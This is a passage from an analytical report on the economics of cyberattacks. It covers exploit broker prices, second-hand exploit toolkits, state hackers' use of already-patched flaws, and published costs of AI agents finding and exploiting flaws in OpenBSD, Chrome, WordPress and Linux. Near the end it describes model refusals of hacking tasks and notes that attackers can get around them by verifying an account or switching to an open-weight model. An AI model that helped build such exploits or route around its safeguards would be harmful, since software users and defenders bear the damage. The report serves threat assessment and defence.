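Legal protection also lowers an attacker's costs. In the earlier example based on Schechter and Smith's formula, the risk of punishment cost the thief $10,000 per theft. Prosecutors allege that the i-Soon employees knew they risked US sanctions and criminal charges, but Axios considered it unlikely that China would extradite them. An attacker in their position can ignore most of that $10,000, and can also hire staff who would refuse to work for a criminal.

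Some sellers choose their customers, so what an attacker can buy depends on more than its budget. NSO's proposal was for government agencies. The eight components that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant were meant for the "exclusive use" of the US government and select allies, according to a US Treasury statement that MeriTalk quotes. Operation Zero then sold them to at least one unauthorised user, who would not have been entitled to buy them from Trenchant at any price.

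Sanctions restrict the market further, though unevenly. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm King & Spalding, this was the first use of a law on the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions generally prohibit Americans from doing business with the broker, so an American researcher who sells to it now risks prosecution and may demand a higher price. A Russian agency that buys from it faces no new legal obstacle at home, but may find fewer exploits for sale.

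### Second-hand exploits

An attacker may not have to pay F if somebody else already has. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that researchers widely attribute to the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch, and anyone could then download it for free. The WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world in May, and the NotPetya malware did the same in June.

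Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a toolkit of 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, for iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's researchers saw three groups use it during 2025. In February they captured parts of it from a surveillance company's customer, who was using it against carefully chosen targets. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites and limited it to selected visitors. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had placed it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone and stole from cryptocurrency wallets.

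Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the Coruna toolkit, according to *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026). If so, the toolkit passed from a US government contractor to a gang of thieves. Google's researchers don't know how it travelled, but they think its spread suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. Apple has put the development cost of the exploit chains in commercial spyware at millions of dollars, and Coruna has five chains. The criminals may have paid a small fraction of that, though nobody has published a price.

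The toolkit had lost value by then. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first captured the code, Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw the toolkit used, and the toolkit doesn't work on an iPhone with current software. A secret exploit is worth a lot to a government that wants to read one minister's messages, and sharing it would put that value at risk. Once the flaw is public, the owner has much less to lose by selling. The next buyer can use the exploit on anyone who hasn't updated. In the formula, F is now the second-hand price, and detection destroys little value because the flaw is already public.

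Coruna also makes it risky to classify attackers by their tools. An investigator who found the toolkit on a phone in early 2025 might reasonably have inferred that the attacker was a government customer with a budget in the millions. By December, the same code could have come from a criminal who had bought it secondhand.

### A state group that used only old flaws

A state with expensive tools may choose to use cheap ones. In *Poisoned Source* (2026), the French security company Sekoia attributes a campaign against iPhones and Android phones, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a hacking group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The service could presumably afford zero-days, but the campaign used only flaws that Apple and Google had fixed before it began, according to Helme's *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites* (2026).

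The attackers put their effort into reaching people, breaking into some websites directly and building lookalikes of others. One lookalike copied the site of a London hotel near the Ministry of Defence, perhaps to catch visiting diplomats (Markovic 2026, *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits*). From 27 August to 3 September, the attackers also controlled the tracking script made by Plerdy, a Ukrainian analytics company. The script runs on thousands of websites, including those of the Ukrainian army, special forces and makers of military equipment. The attackers' code checked each visitor's phone and, if it was out of date, sent matching exploits.

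One of the exploit chains was DarkSword, a commercially developed iPhone kit. It worked against iOS 18.5 and gave the attackers messages, photos, passwords and much else, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). A month earlier, Helme's company had found cryptocurrency thieves using the same kit. Despite their very different budgets, an intelligence service and a gang of thieves were using the same exploits, and they differed mostly in whom they could reach and what they wanted from the phones.

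Google had already linked APT29, with moderate confidence, to attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024 (Lecigne, *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*). Those attacks also relied on patched flaws, with exploits that NSO and Intellexa had used earlier. Google told The Record that it did not know how the group had acquired the exploits, or whether either company had knowingly sold them to the Russian government.

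Old exploits make sense when an attacker wants to compromise many phones and doesn't much mind which ones. Nobody has published the real figures for the Plerdy script, but suppose, for illustration, that it reached 100,000 visitors, 5% of them had a vulnerable phone, and the whole operation cost $500,000. Each of the 5,000 compromised phones would have cost $100, an eightieth of NSO's lowest price for an extra phone in 2016. Exposure didn't end the campaign at once. Helme found the attackers' code on the website of an American chemical industry organisation on 2 September, and it was still there on 5 November, the day after Sekoia's report.

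The low average cost would not help an attacker who needed one particular person's messages. If that person's phone were up to date, the campaign would have failed however many other phones it captured, and the attacker would have had to pay for a zero-day or find another way in. Sekoia could not tell whether the group was after particular visitors or as many phones as possible. The same spending would give very different costs per success under those two goals.

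## How far has AI lowered the cost of finding and exploiting flaws?

An attack's average cost per target is F/n + m, and AI has cut F, the one-time cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. AI agents, models that work through long tasks using tools such as a command line, now do much of the searching and programming that skilled people used to do. Published costs for their work range from about $4 for finding one flaw to about $40,000 for a complete exploit chain. These figures are hard to compare, partly because some leave out failed attempts.

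In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws and asked it to exploit them. Each run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so a working exploit cost $3.52/0.4, or $8.80, including the failed runs. At that price, exploits for well-documented flaws could not get much cheaper. Agents have since become able to find flaws that nobody has described, and to exploit software that large companies work hard to defend.

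### One successful run and the whole search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April 2026, gives one of the fullest accounts of what a search for flaws costs. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They gave each agent a one-paragraph request to find a flaw and started different agents on different files. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old error that lets an outsider crash the machine, cost under $50.

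Carlini and colleagues warned that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The average run cost up to $20, and one run in a thousand found this flaw. At that rate, RAND's weakest attacker, with $1,000, could pay for about 50 runs and would have a 5% chance of success, whereas at $50 per flaw the same budget would find 20. Spending $20,000 would give a chance of about 63%, and a 95% chance would require about $60,000.

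Even $20,000 is a rough estimate, since it rests on one success. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected cost would be about $3,600 to $790,000. But the agents started on different files, so the runs weren't alike and the true uncertainty is hard to state.

An attacker who would settle for any flaw in OpenBSD could pay much less, because the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500. Carlini and colleagues considered them less serious than the crash, though, and even the crash gives an attacker no control over the machine. The team also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. These runs found several important flaws, but the one the team described in detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

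Exploiting flaws has usually cost more than finding them. In March, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws already found in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Finding the flaws cost roughly a tenth as much. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. If the number of attempts was the same, each exploit would cost about a ninth as much even if each attempt cost ten times as much. Both sets of exploits worked only against a test version of Firefox without its sandbox.

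Failed runs add less to the cost of an exploit when success is common. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, from which it selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The two exploits they described in detail cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Those prices leave out failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs no more than a successful one, counting the failures would less than double the price, whereas for OpenBSD it multiplied the price by about 400. Both exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine and depend on a setting that is off by default.

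In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a batch of Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. The exploits give an intruder who can already use a computer higher privileges on it. Mythos also built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox security patches.

### A WordPress exploit for $25

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports a much lower cost of $25 for finding a remote code execution (RCE) flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model that anyone could use by subscription. A researcher at the security company gave the model WordPress's source code and adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published after the model solved a mathematical conjecture. The prompt asked for up to four agents to work for at least six hours. The agents found a flaw that exposed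 a site's database to any visitor. The researcher then asked whether it could lead to full control of the site, and had a working exploit about four hours later. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* puts the total time at just over ten hours.

The $25 is the search's share of a subscription fee. The search used half of a week's allowance on a $200-a-month plan, which costs about $50 a week. OpenAI charges the same fee however much of the allowance a customer uses, so the $25 doesn't measure the computing that the search used. A heavy user can use more computing than the fee would buy at pay-per-use prices. An attacker could run about eight such searches a month on one plan before having to buy another or pay by use.

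The figure also excludes the researcher's labour. The researcher knew from experience that models sometimes claim success by assuming unlikely settings, and wrote the prompt to prevent this. They also tested the result on a fresh installation and spent the next day working out what the model had done. If this work took 15 hours at $100 an hour, it cost $1,500, or 60 times the AI bill. A criminal could skip the written report but would still need enough skill to write a suitable prompt and recognise a real result.

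We can't tell from one success how often the same prompt would fail on other software. Researchers who search for ten hours and find nothing have little reason to publish, so the published cases are probably more successful than usual. If one search in 20 succeeded, the AI cost per exploit would be $500. Even if labour brought the total to tens of thousands of dollars, it would still be far below $500,000.

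The $500,000, though, is a price that brokers advertise, and the actual payment can be far lower, as it was for Williams. Nobody has published what it would have cost a skilled team to find the same flaw without AI, so these figures don't show that the cost fell by a factor of 20,000. Searchlight Cyber considered WordPress one of the most hardened targets and said it had not had a meaningful flaw of this kind this decade, which suggests that the cost without AI would have been substantial.

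Searchlight Cyber withheld the details over a weekend so that site owners could update. During that time, two other security companies, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the whole chain. Attackers with similar skill could have done the same and attacked sites that had not yet updated.

### A Chrome exploit chain in six days

The security company XBOW built a three-flaw exploit chain for Google's Chrome browser between 2 and 7 August 2026. The chain runs code on a Windows computer when its user merely loads a web page. The $250,000 in headlines about the chain is the reward Google paid XBOW, the maximum in its Chrome bounty programme, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). It is not the cost of the work or a broker's price. XBOW calculated from its usage logs that the six days cost about $40,000 in AI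 charges.

One researcher directed the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. The researcher chose where to look, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. Google already knew about one of the flaws, and the chain survived only because XBOW had prepared replacements. The $40,000 includes that week's failed attempts but not the researcher's wages or the earlier work, which began after a staff meeting in January. XBOW's first Chrome chain took two months.

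Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimated in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that before AI language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for the same work. That is 24 to 36 months of one person's work, or roughly 500 to 750 working days, so the labour fell by a factor of about a hundred. The cost fell less, to about a tenth. At $15,000 per month of a specialist's time, the team would have cost $360,000 to $540,000, while the new method cost perhaps $45,000, including a week of the researcher's time. Both comparisons rely on a rough estimate of the earlier labour from a company with an interest in showing that its methods are fast.

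Other teams using AI needed much longer. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that took three months of part-time effort, ending in early June. Models from three companies did most of the work, and the team collected $117,000 in rewards. Calif's chain and XBOW's used different flaws and reached different parts of the browser, so their times aren't directly comparable. Still, a planner who assumes that any attacker with $40,000 could have a Chrome exploit within a week is treating the fastest published result as typical.

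AI models need less human help to write exploits than they did. In Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, a researcher named Pedhapati spent $2,283 on AI charges and about 20 hours guiding the model to exploit an outdated version of Chrome. At $100 an hour, his time would have cost about $2,000, nearly as much as the model. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had exploited the page-rendering part of a recent version with only limited nudges. A complete attack on Chrome also has to escape the browser's sandbox.

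### One Chrome flaw at three prices

Most of these cases involve different targets, so they can't show how fast the cost is falling. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, repeatedly tested publicly available models on the same critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw did not appear in the models' training data. An early attempt by the best model of the time ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. By July 2026 a model could find it for $43. In September, one of the seven models tested found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

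The price fell about tenfold in two months, a drop that would take five years under Moore's law. The cost of finding the flaw also fell faster than the price of computing could have, because better models need fewer steps and waste less effort.

Xint knew that the flaw was there, so its testers could stop when a model found it. An attacker would not know, and has to decide how long to keep searching a program that may contain nothing findable. The $4.24 is therefore more comparable to OpenBSD's $50 than to its $20,000. It also covers only finding the flaw. XBOW had to combine a flaw in the same JavaScript engine with two others, which took most of a week.

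The early model failed after 25 hours, and a bigger budget might not have helped it. Some flaws may be out of reach for a given model at any practical price until a better model brings the cost down to a few dollars.

### Success rates under a spending cap

Controlled tests avoid the bias towards published successes because researchers choose the targets beforehand and report every result. *Beyond Success Rate* had each model try 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, three times each. In each puzzle, the model must break into a small test system and retrieve a secret string of text. The researchers recorded the spending on every attempt, then calculated how many attempts would have succeeded under a lower spending cap.

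| Model | Solved within $0.80 per attempt | Solved within $2.10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

These curves are the closest equivalent in hacking to the key-search formula, since they give the probability of reaching a stated goal on a stated budget. Unlike in a key search, doubling the budget here does not double the chance of success. GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 percentage points from the extra $1.30, because it solved most puzzles for less than $0.80, while Opus 4.8 gained almost 19 points. The researchers applied the lower cap to finished runs, and the agents had no information about any budget, so an agent told to limit its spending might do better.

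The study put GPT-5.5's cost at $1.16 per solved puzzle, which is the cost of all three attempts at every puzzle, including failures, divided by the number of puzzles solved. Dividing by the number of successful attempts instead gives about $0.39. The puzzles are easier than real attacks in other ways, because each one has a solution, they have been public for years, and a failed attempt loses only the money spent on it.

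Extra spending helped defenders less. In the same study, agents investigated a recorded intrusion by searching a company's security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) reported that their system, running on two of Google's Gemini models, broke into all 104 of the deliberately flawed web applications that XBOW had published as a test. This cost $478.99 in AI charges, or about $4.61 per application. They generated a new secret string for each application, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. A human expert with 20 years' experience had solved about 85% of the set in 40 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to about $45 per success.

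The $4.61 appears to include the cost of many failed runs. Narisetty and Kore estimate that the models wrote about 9 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge, at roughly 100 per turn. This implies about 90,000 turns, of which the 104 recorded successes took about 1,100. If those estimates are right, a successful run by itself cost about six cents, and nearly all the money went on other runs.

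The low price also depends on about 50 tools that the system gained or improved during the campaign, many of them in response to failures on the same 104 applications. Once the right tool existed, the system solved the hardest applications in a median of two turns. A target that required a new kind of tool would cost more. The developers, who work for a security company, didn't publish the tools or the attacks because they considered them too dangerous, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

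### Models that attackers cannot buy

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason for the restriction. An ordinary attacker in April therefore could not have repeated the $20,000 OpenBSD search with Mythos Preview without stealing the model or someone's access to it.

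In October there was also a gap between what a laboratory could do and what its customers could buy. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased internal model had produced over the previous few months, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. These results are better evidence of ability than of price. In April, Mythos Preview scanned Linux several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not exploit any of them. The unreleased model wrote an exploit that takes full control of certain Linux servers without a password or any action by a user.

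*Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and Zero-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (Baran, 2026) stressed that these were laboratory tests and that the software makers had released fixes. It also found small discrepancies between the account and some public records, for example over which part of Windows contained one of the flaws. But Google's own release notes credit Anthropic for several of the Chrome flaws.

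How much the restriction raises an attacker's costs depends on how far the withheld model is ahead of others. Companies with access to Mythos Preview praised it. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* pointed out that such reports don't necessarily show a large improvement in finding flaws, since earlier models might have found the same ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be the best overall AI model for cybersecurity* cited research by the company Aisle suggesting that much cheaper models have most of the same ability. By June, according to Axios, some open-source models were finding flaws about as well.

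Those doubts concern finding flaws. In writing exploits, the gap between withheld and public models was very large in April, when Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits and Anthropic's best public model had produced two. The gap did not last long, as XBOW built its Chrome chain with a publicly available model less than four months later. A planner could treat the price of an attack with a withheld model as an early sign of what the price with a public model may be within the year.

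Companies also restrict what public models will do. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved only 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed an identity check at OpenAI, the same model solved 87.2%. The researchers ran the two tests at different times and caution that other things may have changed between them. But if the check caused most of the increase, two attackers with the same budget and the same model could get very different results depending on whether they used a verified account.

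An attacker whose requests are refused can switch to another model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused nothing in the same test and solved 86.4% of the puzzles at $1.45 each, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. For puzzles of this difficulty, refusals by American companies' models would have cost an attacker about 30 cents per puzzle. The difference could be much larger for a Chrome exploit chain if only the strongest models can build one.

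### What the totals leave out

The table lists what each published total covers. None includes wages.

| Result | Model | What people did | AI spending | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Firefox exploits, March (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6, public | Supplied known flaws | About $4,000 | Included |
| OpenBSD crash flaw, April (Carlini and colleagues) | Mythos Preview, restricted | Wrote a short prompt, checked reports | Under $20,000 | Included |
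| Two Linux exploits, April (Carlini and colleagues) | Mythos Preview, restricted | Supplied known flaws, chose two successes to describe | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | Left out |
| WordPress chain, July (Searchlight Cyber) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, public | Wrote a detailed prompt, tested the result | About $25 of a subscription | One search, which succeeded |
| 104 web applications, July (Narisetty and Kore) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, public | Built the system, repaired broken test sites | $479 | Apparently included |
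| Chrome chain, August (Dolan-Gavitt) | GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Directed the agents for six days | About $40,000 | Included for those six days |
| One Chrome flaw, September (Xint) | A public model | Chose a flaw they already knew | $4.24 | One successful search |

Checking the results takes skilled people. Anthropic hired security contractors to confirm each report before sending it to a software maker. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. This work burdens defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to check and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works and can test it in private. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that the model had found.

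Attackers spend more than researchers to make an exploit reliable. Carlini and colleagues expected their two Linux exploits to break if someone just rebuilt the operating system with different settings. Exploit sellers can charge extra for adapting and maintaining an exploit, and the AI bill for one demonstration on one version doesn't cover that work. AI may also make adaptation cheaper, but the published totals don't measure this.

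Most of the tests also took place where nobody was watching for intruders. The October attack on Linux in Anthropic's laboratory took about 53 minutes, during which the administrators of a real server might have noticed it. But attackers have less reason to avoid detection as exploits get cheaper. If each use has a 20% chance of exposing the exploit, that risk adds $100,000 to the cost of attacking each target with a $500,000 exploit, but only $8,000 with a $40,000 one.

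### From a cheap exploit to a cheap attack

A cheaper exploit lowers the cost of an attack only if the route that uses it is then the cheapest. In the customer database example, the attack cost $60,000 with a stolen password. If AI cut the price of the exploit from $150,000 to $40,000, the zero-day route would cost $90,000, including $50,000 to search the company's network for the database after breaking in. The attacker would still choose the password. The exploit would have to cost less than $10,000 to make the attack cheaper. At $2,000, the total would be $52,000, nearly all of it for the search.

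The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether agents can do that part of the work. Its assessment, quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, concluded that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to MindStudio, a software company, Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

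AISI's tests limit an agent by tokens instead of dollars, and *Beyond Success Rate* describes budgets of millions of tokens. Tom's Hardware had no token price for Mythos, but expected it to cost more than Claude Opus 4.6, which came second in AISI's tests. At $100 an hour, the human expert's 20 hours would cost $2,000, so with a 30% success rate the agent is cheaper if each attempt costs less than $600. That success rate comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the break-even price anywhere from about $130 to $1,300 per attempt.

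That calculation assumes the attacker can keep trying. In a real company, a failed attempt may alert the security staff, who would then defend the network better against the next one. The human expert might also fail, and AISI's 20-hour estimate is for an expert who finishes.

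## Have broker prices and bounties followed the cost down?

XBOW estimates that a Chrome exploit chain now costs roughly a tenth as much to produce as it did before AI language models. Public evidence is too thin to show whether exploit prices have fallen too. Buyers rarely disclose what they pay, and nearly all public broker offers date from before 2026, the year AI costs fell fastest. Bounty programmes are easier to follow. Apple has raised its top reward, while Google has stopped accepting one kind of report because so many were worthless.

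### How a shorter life lowers an exploit's value

A seller normally won't accept less than the cost of producing an exploit divided by the expected number of customers, and a buyer won't pay more than the access is worth. AI lowers the seller's limit by making exploits cheaper to build. It also lowers the buyer's limit, because other people with the same tools are more likely to find the same flaw and get it patched, after which the exploit stops working on updated machines.

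Suppose access is worth v a month to a buyer, and the flaw stays secret for L months on average. If the buyer would go on using the exploit for as long as it lasted, it is worth

V = v × L.

At $10,000 a month, an exploit with an expected life of seven years is worth $840,000. If its expected life drops to one year, its value falls by six-sevenths, to $120,000.

A decade ago, seven years was a realistic estimate of how long a zero-day exploit would last. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 of them for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and put their average life at 6.9 years. They also estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. Ellis thinks these figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026.

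Outsiders would have to discover exploits at about 16 times the current rate to cut the average life to one year, though. An average life of seven years means losing about 14% of exploits a year. If outsiders' discoveries account for 5.7 points of that, other causes, such as a maker rewriting the code, account for the rest. Doubling the rate of outside discovery would therefore cut the average life only to about five years. AI may have raised the rate 16-fold for a few heavily searched programs, but nobody has measured it.

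A buyer's loss also depends on how long the buyer needs access. The table keeps the value at $10,000 a month and holds the monthly chance of losing the exploit constant.

| Buyer needs access for | Value if the average life is seven years | Value if the average life is one year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as it lasts | $840,000 | $120,000 | 86% |
| One year | $112,000 | $76,000 | 32% |
| One month | $9,900 | $9,600 | 3% |

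When exploits become short-lived, an intelligence service that wants to watch somebody for years loses most of their value, while a thief who plans to use one for a month loses almost nothing. Sellers would then have less reason to hold out for the intelligence service, which would pay only 1.6 times as much as a buyer with a one-year operation, down from 7.5 times when exploits last longer.

Lower prices don't always make long-term access cheaper. If the $840,000 exploit halved in price but lasted one year instead of seven, the buyer would pay $35,000 per month of use instead of $10,000. Maintenance is an additional cost. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of work a month to keep up with the target's updates, so maintenance would cost as much as the chain itself after 35 months.

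Demand could also push prices up. If AI lets a small agency sort through messages from a thousand phones, access to each phone may be worth more to it, and agencies that have never bought exploits might start. A sevenfold rise in v would cancel the fall in L from seven years to one.

### Offers since 2025

Broker offers moved in both directions in 2025. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, Operation Zero cut its top offer for a phone exploit chain from $20 million to $2.5 million in August. In March it had offered up to $4 million for a chain against the messaging app Telegram. Also in August, TechCrunch reported that a new start-up was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

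AI seems unlikely to explain Operation Zero's eightfold price cut, because another buyer was offering the old price for much the same thing. The cut also came months before the AI results of 2026. The compilation treats the $20 million price as a marketing announcement, so the cut may only have brought the advertised price closer to what Operation Zero was willing to pay.

In 2024, the broker Crowdfense announced a $9 million offer for a text-message attack on phones, up from a maximum of $3 million in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

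Zerodium, which was the first to publish its prices, no longer does so. In January 2025 it replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key, according to PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on the company. Researchers could use the key to send it private messages, so it may still be buying exploits. In China, regulation has hidden most of the open buying programmes from the public, according to Trend Micro.

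Newer buyers are hard to assess. IRIS C2, which describes itself as a Virginia company selling offensive security tools, has advertised million-dollar payouts for exploits. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reported in July that the two people running it are convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies. Anyone can publish a price list, so averaging IRIS C2's offers with Crowdfense's would produce a meaningless number.

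Criminal sellers' asking prices are available into 2026. Positive Technologies recorded an $80,000 listing in May for an exploit against Joomla, a rival to WordPress, alongside the $105,000 listing for WordPress itself. Zerodium's 2019 list had offered $100,000 for remote code execution in either. These similar figures are weak evidence that prices stayed flat over the seven years, because Zerodium's was a buyer's maximum and the forum figures are anonymous sellers' opening requests. Two months after the WordPress listing, Searchlight Cyber found a WordPress flaw with $25 of AI use. No later listing is available to show whether sellers lowered their prices.

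In the forum study that Antipov described, one seller advertised five flaws in a single WordPress plug-in, and another offered a bundle of seven in plug-ins for subscriptions and logins. These bundles may be a sign that flaws in plug-ins have become easy and cheap to find. Bundling is not new, however, since the US company Endgame was selling packages of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million in 2011.

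Nobody appears to publish a series of sale prices for exploits. Dellago, Simpson and Woods found in 2022 that brokers' published maximum prices had risen by about 44% a year, but those were offers, not completed sales. The closest the compilation has to a series of actual payments is for Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells tools for unlocking phones. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded it $4.95 million in 2021 and $11.11 million in 2025. The increase could reflect higher prices or more purchases, and the figures end before the large fall in AI costs.

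### Do flaws in popular software lose value before anyone sells them?

Without sale prices, people in the trade have had to argue from what they see of supply and demand. D'Antoine (2026) presents one side in *Introducing the Half-Day*, an August essay published by Margin Research, a New York security firm. A half-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but that a buyer has to assume will soon become known because AI models search the software so heavily. It is technically a zero-day, but d'Antoine considers it "halfway to n" even before a researcher finds it.

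According to d'Antoine, many of the best exploit developers now help to train models at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Those models learn on the most popular software, which is also what governments most want to break into. The expertise that used to make an exploit exclusive is therefore becoming a tool that many people can use at once.

The lifetime model shows how an exploit could lose value while it is still for sale. If a sale takes two months, an exploit with an average life of seven years has about a 2% chance of no longer working by the time the buyer gets it. The chance is 15% with an average life of one year and nearly 50% with an average life of three months. A seller who expects to lose half the stock before delivery has to charge more for the rest or sell faster, and buyers have to decide sooner how much risk they will accept.

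Other risks would lower the price further. The exploit may duplicate one the customer already has, or a rival may have it too. If the seller found the flaw with someone else's model, the model's owner may be able to see the work. Some customers may believe that their own AI tools will soon produce everything they need. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, and thinks half-days still have some value.

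XBOW's Chrome chain fits this account, since Google already knew about one of its three flaws. Three flaws are far too few to estimate a rate, but a customer who had paid millions for such a chain and had no replacement flaws ready would have lost it within days.

Vlcek makes the opposing case in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. He argues that finding flaws is not becoming a commodity, because the best exploits cost more than ever. He is the chief executive of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and would lose business if customers came to think that any public model could do the same job.

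Vlcek agrees with much of d'Antoine's reasoning. He accepts that flaws that can be found with a simple request to a public model have lost most of their value, because everyone who asks finds the same ones, and he writes that their period of exclusivity is "pretty much zero". He also thinks that exploits for publicly known flaws have become easy to automate. They disagree about the hardest flaws in the most popular software. Vlcek thinks these become more valuable as the easy ones disappear, while d'Antoine thinks that flaws in popular software will now stay secret for the shortest time.

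His evidence is that top prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and between $7 million and $9 million "today". But the last figures match Crowdfense's 2024 list, so they can't show how prices responded to the models of 2026. He also writes that Chrome and Safari exploits "trade" at $3 million, but Crowdfense's list gives maximum prices of $3 million for Chrome and $3.5 million for Safari, and nobody has shown that Crowdfense paid either amount. Even if all of the increase were real, it could have come from harder targets or higher demand, as could the rise in Zerodium's Android price.

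Vlcek's better evidence is that different tools searching the same code report different flaws, with little overlap. A customer told him that its own system had found flaws every vendor missed, and that the vendors had found flaws its system missed. Calif's and XBOW's Chrome chains, built within months of each other, also used different flaws. If overlap is small, someone who finds a flaw can expect to be the only one who knows about it for a while.

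Small overlap also implies that many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. If two tools each find 50 flaws and share only five, the same method puts the total at 50 × 50 / 5, or 500. Each flaw found by one tool then has only a one in ten chance of turning up in the other's results, which helps keep it secret. But a buyer can choose among hundreds of substitutes, which should hold its price down. The estimate is too high if each tool specialises in certain kinds of flaw, but Vlcek says the supply is nowhere near exhausted. High prices would then have to come from the difficulty of turning flaws into reliable chains, which XBOW did in six days.

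In April, Ellis expected the market to split. A few government customers would keep paying millions for complete chains against the hardest targets, many smaller customers would buy cheap ready-made tools, and the middle of the market would shrink. In that case, d'Antoine and Vlcek could both be right, about different exploits. The prediction depends on experts with AI staying well ahead of AI on its own. As evidence, Ellis cited a 2025 US government competition for automated flaw-finding systems, in which teams of human specialists who had built their own AI took the top three places.

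### Why attackers may not need the expensive exploits

Attackers who can get in through an old flaw have no reason to pay for an exploit for an undisclosed one. TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* studied criminal forums from January 2023 to January 2026 and left out sellers who looked like scammers. About 70% of the exploits buyers asked for targeted flaws more than two years old, and most buyers who named a price would pay at least $5,000.

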